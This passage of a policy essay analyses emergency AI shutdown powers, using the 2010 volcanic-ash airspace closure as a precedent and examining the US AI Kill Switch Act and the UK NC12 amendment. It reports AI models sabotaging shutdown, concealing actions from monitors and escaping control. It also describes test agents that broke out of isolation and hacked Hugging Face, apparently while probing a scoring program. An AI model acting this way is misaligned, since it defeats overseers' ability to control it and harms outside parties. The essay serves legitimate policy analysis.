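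The delays also seem to have mattered less than one would expect from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top model, though European developers could build applications with it immediately. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. In the first five months of 2026, none of the companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain or the EU. GovAI now thinks that American national-security concerns may be a greater barrier for Europeans than their own regulation.

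*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the report's authors, who wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. They should, but they cannot use a percentage of releases in the pause calculation, because it measures neither the money lost nor the harm that privacy rules prevented. These delays are also hard to correct, because when a company holds back a product out of uncertainty about the law, there is no order to appeal. GovAI suggests that delays may have become rarer partly because regulators clarified how the law applies, which is a reason to publish conditions in advance.

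### The ash cloud of April 2010

In April 2010 European authorities imposed a total restriction on flying through volcanic ash, gathered evidence while it was in force and replaced it within a week. Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in ash over Indonesia, though the crew restarted them and landed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, therefore advised pilots to avoid ash at any concentration. ICAO acknowledged in its manual that there were "no agreed values of ash concentration" that made flying hazardous (quoted in Alemanno, 2010, *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis*). Avoiding all ash had worked where aircraft could fly around a cloud, but the ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull covered much of Europe.

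Britain's air traffic controllers stopped handling commercial flights in the affected airspace at midday on 15 April. At the peak, 17 EU countries had closed their airspace completely. Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights, and about 10 million passengers could not travel. On the worst two days the closures grounded just under 30 per cent of the world's scheduled passenger capacity, according to *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), a briefing from the airlines' trade body, IATA. *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions*, an Oxford Economics study for the aircraft maker Airbus, estimated that the first week cost the world economy about $4.7 billion.

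*A history of ash and aviation* is the British Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) own account of how the rule changed. From 16 April the CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations about whether aircraft could safely fly through slightly more ash. Over the weekend, empty passenger jets followed research aircraft through the ash, and engineers inspected the jets' engines before and after, as the CAA describes elsewhere. Engine manufacturers asked for more data before accepting any new limit. On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into three zones, but the manufacturers still disagreed about how much ash was safe.

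The CAA's board met at 5:30 p.m. on 20 April and set the limit at 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. British airspace reopened at 10 p.m., and nine manufacturers publicly supported the new limit. Their earlier caution was understandable, since people would have blamed them for a crash, while the airlines were paying for the cancelled flights. The decision needed a body willing to take responsibility for setting a limit.

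The evidence is mixed on whether the closure was a false alarm. BBC News (2010) reported the next day that, in early analyses of research flights, the ash had peaked at 0.0004 grams per cubic metre, a fifth of the new limit. Under the new rule, much of the closure would have been unnecessary. But the aircraft had sampled only some of the cloud, and the limit had been worked out in a few days. Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles*, found that the ash was especially sharp and abrasive. This supports the original fear but does not show how much of the ash an engine can tolerate.

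The decision was hard because nobody could tell on 15 April whether the risk of a crash was high enough to justify closure. As a rough calculation, if a crash counts as $2 billion of harm, a closure that cost $4.7 billion and stopped 100,000 flights was worthwhile only if more than about one in 43,000 of those flights would have crashed.

Later official reviews mostly defended the closure but criticised the rule. In Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010), a minister in the new British government told MPs that the closure had followed the manufacturers' advice, but that complete avoidance could not be a long-term solution. The European Commission's *Volcanic ash disruption* (2011) calls the old guidelines unsuitable and adds that the information needed for an accurate risk assessment was not available during the crisis. Closing the airspace on 15 April was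 therefore reasonable, and the avoidable mistake came earlier, when nobody collected the data needed to support a limit. Britain had dropped volcanic ash from its assessment of major risks in 2009, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

The new limit still closed airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland for several days in early May, when ash exceeded it. The case is an imperfect guide to AI, because ash cannot deliberately evade a safeguard and nobody suspected the authorities of closing airspace to punish an airline. But regulators had no agreed scale for jailbreaks in June 2026, much as they had none for ash in 2010.

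### Writing the way out into the order

When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in 2011, British officials could now restrict flights by ash density instead of either closing the airspace or leaving it fully open. They divided the ash into bands, and airlines had to make a safety case to fly through the denser ones. The CAA now sets the boundaries at 0.2, 2 and 4 milligrams per cubic metre. An AI regulator could similarly start by blocking one function, then limit access to vetted users, and suspend the whole model only if that failed. Maldonado suggests putting a model's ability to write attack code behind extra safeguards while the company repairs the flaw.

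Imposing restrictions in stages encourages officials to act early, because the first step does little harm if they are wrong. It also makes it easier to back down, since an official can move from a suspension to a partial restriction without admitting a mistake. But mild restrictions attract little scrutiny, so officials may impose too many and forget to lift them. Officials also need to be able to skip the early stages when the danger is severe.

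An order should state what will end it, which the June order did not do. A clear condition encourages the company to repair the flaw quickly and makes it harder for officials to add unrelated demands later. For example, an order could end once evaluators have tried the reported jailbreak 300 times without success, which would give them 95 per cent confidence that it works less than 1 per cent of the time. Even that may not be enough, because a jailbreak that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A precise condition also tempts the company to block only the exact prompts in the test and leave close variants working, so evaluators should keep some prompts secret. Because a company cannot repair a flaw that does not exist, the order should also end if officials cannot confirm the danger by a set date.

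Scheduled re-testing provides that confirmation. If an order stays in force until the agency tests again, the agency has little reason to hurry, so a missed test should normally end the restriction. The company could then withhold access until the deadline passes, so the law should extend the deadline by the length of any delay the company causes. An outside evaluator should run at least some of the tests, because officials who issued the order will not want to find that it was unnecessary.

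Compensation can repair some of the financial damage. In 2011 officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of *E. coli*, which investigators later traced to sprouted seeds. The EU then paid vegetable growers more than €200 million. American law rarely requires such payments for a temporary restriction. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. When governments closed airspace because of volcanic ash, EU law still required airlines to look after stranded passengers.

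Promising compensation can encourage companies to report their own flaws. Governments pay farmers for animals slaughtered to stop foot-and-mouth disease partly so that farmers will report infections. But a company that expects full compensation has less reason to test its safeguards before launch. The government could pay only part of a company's loss, and nothing if the company concealed the flaw.

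Liability can also make officials too reluctant to act. In the invented example, a five-day pause costs $200 million, and 99 in 100 pauses are false alarms. If the agency had to pay for the false alarms from its own budget, it would spend an average of $198 million per pause. The $500 million of harm that each pause prevents on average would not appear in its accounts, so it would tend not to act, even though society gains. Paying from general taxation weakens this effect but also removes some of the pressure on the agency to be careful. If the law punishes only missed dangers, officials can instead become too cautious. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later, but the case still gave advisers good reason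 to avoid reassuring the public.

A published review costs much less than compensation and can correct the procedure for next time. Eleven months after the ash cloud, UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) reported MPs' criticism that the British government often sought scientific advice only after an emergency had begun. Officials who expect such a review have a reason to record their evidence and doubts, though some will write memos mainly to protect themselves. Reviewers should judge officials on what they knew at the time. They should also examine some warnings that officials did not act on, because officials will learn to stop raising the alarm if reviewers examine only false alarms.

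## How well would the proposed AI shutdown laws guard against abuse?

Two proposals from 2026 would give officials powers specifically to shut down AI. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" over data centres and AI systems in NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Both would replace the improvised approach used in June with a published trigger and a named decision-maker. Their wording determines how far they would restrain a dishonest official or help an honest one.

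### Which companies the American bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a developer to use that ability.

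The duty to maintain a shutdown capability is hard to abuse, and it would be useful even if officials never ordered a shutdown, since a company may need to stop its own model. It is also popular. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence that voters support letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

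The bill covers any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. If a chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. That is seven times the EU's threshold and a little below California's. If cloud prices halve, the same money buys twice as many operations, so the threshold automatically rises. Meanwhile, better training methods make the models below it more capable. A dollar threshold therefore goes out of date faster than one set at a fixed number of operations.

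A company comes under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The revenue condition is ambiguous because "such technology" could mean the particular system or all of a company's large models. Under the narrower reading, every new model is exempt in the year of its launch, when outsiders know least about it. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Under the broader reading, Anthropic's earlier sales would count. Whether the bill covers a model that a developer uses only in-house also depends on which reading applies. The sponsors probably intended the broader one, but a company facing a shutdown would argue for the narrower one.

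These figures might not last long. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities and how developers release their weights, but could also consider any other factor that seems relevant. The bill sets no upper or lower limit on the figures. Regular updates would avoid the delay that has left the EU's threshold at 10^25, but they would also let an official write a definition that fits only one company.

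The main protection is that the Secretary must act by rule, and a rule aimed at one developer would be much easier to notice than a private letter. A fixed delay before each new definition took effect would also stop an official from changing it during a dispute. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill as introduced lets the Secretary redefine only the companies and the technology.

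The bill exempts anyone who runs a system, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Few universities can afford a $100 million model, so this exemption reduces safety only slightly for now. The bill also doesn't cover the state's own systems. No clause mentions them, but an agency that runs its own model earns no revenue from it. Developers who publish their weights may not be covered either, since a download is not obviously "similar" to a hosted service. Even if they were covered, a shutdown order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

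### What counts as an incident

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. Four kinds of event count if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

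- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

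The bill requires a minimum level of harm only for unintended conduct. If a coding agent tidying a folder deletes a log file that the company's monitor relies on, it has arguably concealed an action from the monitor, so the Secretary could issue an order even though nobody has been harmed. The Secretary could find a loss-of-control scenario nearly as easily. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system gaining access to its own weights without permission, but the general definition would also cover a sales assistant that keeps offering discounts its operator did not want.

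It makes sense not to require a minimum level of harm, because a model that hides its abilities from its monitors may be dangerous long before it hurts anyone, and an official who had to wait for a tenth death would act too late. But every developer's products probably conceal small things, so an official who wanted to act against one company could nearly always find an incident. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and a court could strike down a total shutdown ordered over a deleted log, but only after the shutdown had taken effect. It would be safer to count concealment only when it could have kept people from noticing or stopping serious harm.

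The clause on sabotage does not specify who must do the sabotaging or interfering, whereas concealment counts only if the system does it. An official could therefore argue that a company had caused a new incident by being slow to obey one order, and use that incident to justify another order.

The definition is also too narrow for the danger that officials feared in June. The bill probably would not have allowed an order in that case, although Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems the case raised. An order requires an incident that has already occurred. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had died, no system had resisted a shutdown, and Fable 5 was doing what its user asked. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but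 the bill uses the words "credible risk" only in a passage about the technical controls that developers might have to build.

### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

Lieu's office makes the same claim about the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Roll Call reports that the agents ran on a GPT model and another model that OpenAI had not yet released, and quotes OpenAI as saying the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" of hacking ability. The bill excludes testing, though its drafters probably did not have this case in mind, because the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

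OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the agents attacked during an evaluation in which they had been told to find and exploit weaknesses. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment but leaves "other structured testing" undefined. If that phrase also required a controlled environment, it would add little, so Congress must have meant it to cover tests with looser controls. The exclusion also makes sense because developers look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown.

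The government could reply that the exclusion covers the test but not the break-in. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, and its systems were not part of the test in any ordinary sense. Courts often use a specific term to interpret the general phrase that follows it. Here the specific term is red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled when the isolation failed. OpenAI's reading would also let a careless company escape the law by calling any risky operation a test.

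The government has the better argument, because the exclusion is meant to encourage safe testing, and this test harmed an outsider. But the Secretary would have to show that the attack was one of the four kinds of incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. OpenAI had told them to hack, but presumably not for that purpose or against that target, so the attack plausibly meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario. The unreleased model might still be exempt, because it had no customers and no revenue.

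Congress could settle most of this by excluding only behaviour that stays within systems whose owners have agreed to the test. A company could then provoke its models as hard as it liked in a sealed environment, but would lose the exclusion if the models reached someone else's computers without consent.

### What an order could require

An order could make a company stop running a model, end its users' access or shut it down. It could also make the company suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service. This power to suspend goes well beyond rogue AI. After any covered incident, a Secretary who disliked a campaign group could try to have its account suspended over a suspected breach of the terms. The proportionality requirement should prevent this if the group was not involved in the incident.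 But only the company can appeal, and it may not want to challenge the government over one customer. Limiting suspensions to accounts connected with the incident would remove most of the risk.

The bill sets no end date for an order and no condition for lifting one. The Secretary must report to Congress "upon" an order, which suggests promptness but sets no deadline. The report must describe the determination, the actions and the company, but it does not have to explain why a milder measure would not have worked. The bill also requires no vote in Congress, so an order could continue indefinitely without the repeated approval that Ackerman's escalator requires.

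A secrecy clause exempts companies' non-public submissions from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. Without it, companies might hesitate to report a jailbreak that attackers could copy. But the exemption has no time limit and covers incident reports, so outsiders could not check whether the Secretary had shut down one developer over an incident that a competitor had also reported. A published yearly count of incidents and orders by type would help without revealing technical details.

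The order would be hard to hide, because the company must notify its users as far as practicable. The company must also preserve the model's weights and usage records, so a court or an inquiry could have someone repeat a disputed test. Both requirements improve on the export-control letter, which Commerce normally keeps secret.

A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. A company that barely meets the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum fine would soon ruin it. But a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day and could afford to ignore the order for a while. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

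### An appeal to the same official

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then is refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

Reconsideration by the official who issued the order can correct an honest mistake, such as confusing two versions of a model. It does not protect against an order issued in bad faith, and the Secretary never has to respond to the company's evidence. If the Secretary stays silent, the company at least knows within a week that it will have to go to court.

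The deadlines can also pass before a company finishes its repair. Anthropic's repair was ready 18 days after the June order, but under this bill it would have had only two days to ask for reconsideration. It could still have gone to court, where judges would mainly have considered whether the order was lawful when the Secretary issued it. A company that finished its repair on day 61 would have no express right to ask anyone to lift the order. It would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did, with an official who could add unrelated demands.

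Court review is still the Kill Switch Act's best safeguard. Unlike the export-control statute, the bill does not exempt orders from ordinary review, so judges could probably set aside an order that was arbitrary or lacked evidence. They could also suspend the order while they considered the case. But the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain designation and took 200 days to decide the challenge. Customers who lose access to a model have no right to seek this review.

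Officials could also avoid the new limits. Lieu's office complains that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June, but the bill leaves that law as it is. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted fewer conditions could send another letter under it. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new statute the only way to suspend a model for domestic users.

### Sobel's amendment

Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, regulations could give the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that a data centre runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

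1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network or system.
2. The use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not the AI system acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

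All three conditions must hold, so the British trigger is much harder to stretch than the American one. A coding agent that deleted a log file would not pose a catastrophic risk. The minister could act once someone had broken into a system, without waiting for deaths. But the trigger covers only dangers that involve a compromised computer system, so a model that taught someone to make a pathogen would not meet it.

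"Contributed to" is the loosest phrase. If criminals used a chatbot to write the emails that got them into a hospital network, the chatbot contributed to the break-in. If the disruption was large enough, the minister could shut down the data centre that ran the chatbot, along with every unrelated service there. Despite the name "last-resort powers", the amendment does not require the minister to consider milder measures, and a direction can only order a shutdown.

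The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the American bill, worked with Sobel on the amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties backed him. Part of the supporters' argument was about sovereignty. Computer Weekly quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, as saying that Britain is not truly sovereign on AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats on its soil. Sobel told MPs on 16 June that having data centres in Britain lets the government regulate them, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). But the developers of the most capable models are mostly American and can serve British users from data centres abroad, which a British minister cannot switch off.

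ControlAI also suggests that the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The term appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, so the definition would not affect when a minister could act.

Within seven days of a direction, the minister would have to give Parliament the direction and the reasons for it, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. This duty is much firmer than the American one, which requires a report but sets no deadline. But neither House would have to vote, and the direction would stay in force whatever members said in the debate.

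The amendment also lets the High Court confirm, vary or cancel the government's requirements, or order compensation, but only when officials use a separate set of enforcement powers. These powers let officials close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believe that someone has committed, or may be about to commit, an offence under the regulations. Because the court's role does not extend to the shutdown direction, an operator that obeyed the direction would have a weaker remedy than one that resisted until officials turned off its machines.

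An operator that obeyed the direction could still seek ordinary judicial review, which the High Court can hear within days in an urgent case. But judges would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, rather than whether the decision was right, and they seldom award damages. Adding only a few words to the proposed law would extend the High Court's wider powers to the direction itself.

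The enforcement powers could be abused. The offences could include failing to install required equipment or to hold emergency exercises. On a literal reading, a minister could turn off a data centre's systems because its owner had missed a drill. The clause ends with "any other action necessary to control the risk" from an emergency, which suggests that the drafters meant the powers only for emergencies. But they did not write that limit into the powers to close premises and turn off systems.

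Before a data centre could restart, it would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. These requirements suit a real emergency, but after a false alarm there may be nothing to prevent. The amendment does not specify who would decide whether the data centre may restart.

### What happened in the Lords

The Commons did not add NC12 to the bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and two other peers proposed a revised version in the Lords, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version keeps the three-part trigger and the seven-day report. It extends the duties from data-centre operators to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for breaking the regulations.

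The revision also introduced a mistake by adding a subsection on sentences, which changed the numbering, without updating the cross-references. As a result, the duty in the August list to tell a company about its right to go to the High Court refers to the use of "powers" under the subsection on prison sentences, which contains none. A judge would probably see what the drafters meant, but a company facing closure should not have to rely on that.

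In the same list, Clement-Jones proposed letting AISI set safety standards for frontier models, inspect them, and suspend or restrict those that fall short. AISI could use these powers only where a model posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential activities, and ministers would have to provide for notice and appeals. This would let people who understand the evidence make the decision and act before an incident, but the same body would write the standard, run the test and impose the suspension.

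The government rejected a last-resort power in September 2026, and in October it proposed its narrower clause on gathering information after AI incidents.

Ministers had proposed another way to remove a model from essential services. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let them direct, for example, an electricity network to stop using a particular supplier's product. They could do this without an emergency, but only if they considered it a necessary and proportionate response to a national security risk. This power resembles the American supply-chain designation more than a shutdown order.

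The amendments would require ministers to give reasons and, where practicable, to consult the supplier first. Ministers could skip both steps if they thought national security required it, and could forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction existed. Clement-Jones proposed an appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court, which would decide for itself whether the government was right. A company could challenge a fine or a finding that it had broken a direction, but not the direction itself. The High Court route in NC12 has the same limit.

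These amendments contain a sunset clause. In an urgent case, ministers could extend the power to new kinds of company without a vote, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. But anything ministers had already done under the regulations would stay valid, and ministers could make new regulations.

### Is independent review too slow?

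Officials have a good reason to oppose requiring a judge's approval before every order, because a dangerous model may do its damage while lawyers argue. That risk is a poor reason to oppose review that starts after the order takes effect, since the model stays offline while the reviewer works.

American aviation law already lets a separate agency review emergency suspensions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate at once if it finds an emergency. The holder has 48 hours to challenge that finding and must get an answer within five days, the same periods as in the Kill Switch Act. But the challenge goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA. If the NTSB finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying during the full appeal, which the board must decide within 60 days. The Kill Switch Act also has a 60-day limit, but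 it applies to the company's time to sue.

The comparison is imperfect because judging whether a pilot is unsafe is usually easier than judging whether a jailbreak endangers the country, and the NTSB has decades of experience. The NTSB is also less independent of the president, who dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, than it is of the FAA. For AI, a panel of security-cleared judges and a technical evaluator would be harder to intimidate than a board like the NTSB.

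Such a panel could be modelled on the review of urgent surveillance warrants. In Britain, a judge reviews an urgent interception warrant within three working days. If the judge refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the judge can order the agency to destroy what it collected. In the United States, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. In both countries the surveillance must stop unless a judge approves it in time, whereas under the Kill Switch Act an order stays in force if the Secretary does not respond.

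Judges approve most surveillance requests and normally hear only the government's side, so surveillance cases do not prove that quick review catches many mistakes. Review of a shutdown order could be more thorough, because the company knows about the order and can respond to it.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June. An independent decision would have come by Friday 19 June under the aviation timetable, or by Wednesday 17 June under the British one. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. If the order was a false alarm, an independent review could have ended it at least 11 days sooner.

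A stronger objection is that a hurried reviewer may release a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials issue 100 orders of 18 days each, of which 20 target dangerous models and 80 are false alarms. Reviewers lift 56 of the false alarms on day seven. If each day offline costs $40 million, ending those orders 11 days early saves about $24.6 billion. But if a dangerous model released too early does $50 billion of harm, one wrong release costs about twice what the review saves. The review is worthwhile only if reviewers release fewer than about one in 40 of the dangerous models.

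With that much harm at stake, a reviewer should keep a restriction for a few more days even if the chance of danger is modest. The reviewer should also be able to narrow an order, for example so that it blocks only one function, because either mistake does more harm when the only options are a total shutdown and a full release.

### The case for stronger powers

Research on emergency preparedness supports a power that can be used earlier than either proposal allows. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three threats: a powerful system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

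The American bill would cover an escape by a commercial model, though perhaps not by one that a company was testing or using only in-house. NC12 would cover an escape that compromised British systems and posed a catastrophic risk. Neither would do much about stolen weights, because an order to the developer does not stop the thief's copy. NC12 would help only if the thief used a British data centre.

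Both proposals are weakest on biological weapons. The American bill would probably not apply until ten people had died, and NC12 would apply only if a computer system had been compromised. Yet Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the American bill, warns that AI may soon give meaningful help with biological weapons. An official who learns that a working jailbreak for designing pathogens is spreading online should be able to act before anyone is harmed.

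A power to act on a credible risk would be easier to abuse, because an official can invent a prediction more easily than an incident. The law could limit this by allowing only mild measures on weak evidence. For example, officials could block one function for a week after a credible warning, but would need a confirmed incident or an independently repeated test to go further. The American bill mentions suitable measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, but only as options for the technical rules. It does not require the Secretary to try them before a shutdown.

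NC12 is better on preparation. It would require data-centre operators to keep a secure channel to the government and practise receiving an order. In June, by one account, officials needed about 75 minutes to get Anthropic's chief executive into a discussion. Both measures would save time in a real emergency and give a dishonest official very little extra power.

The table compares the two texts at the five points where a safeguard can act.

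| Control point | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Congress defines the incident, but three of the four kinds need no minimum harm; the Secretary redefines the covered companies and technology every year | The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe three things, including a catastrophic risk; the trigger misses dangers that do not involve a compromised computer system |
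| Evidence | The Secretary can demand documents and testimony; the company must preserve the weights and records; nobody outside government checks the evidence before a court does | The minister must give Parliament reasons within seven days but does not have to seek technical advice |
| Exemption | Non-commercial use, companies below the revenue threshold and, in effect, the government's own systems | AI systems that reach few people in Britain and no essential services; in practice, data centres abroad |
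| Enforcement | The order must be proportionate; fines reach $20 million a day; no duty to treat like cases alike | A direction can only order a shutdown; no test of proportionality; no duty to treat like cases alike |
| Reversal | The same official reconsiders, and silence means refusal; the D.C. Circuit can review the order but has no deadline; no end date | The High Court can cancel enforcement action or order compensation for it, but the shutdown direction gets only ordinary judicial review; no end date |
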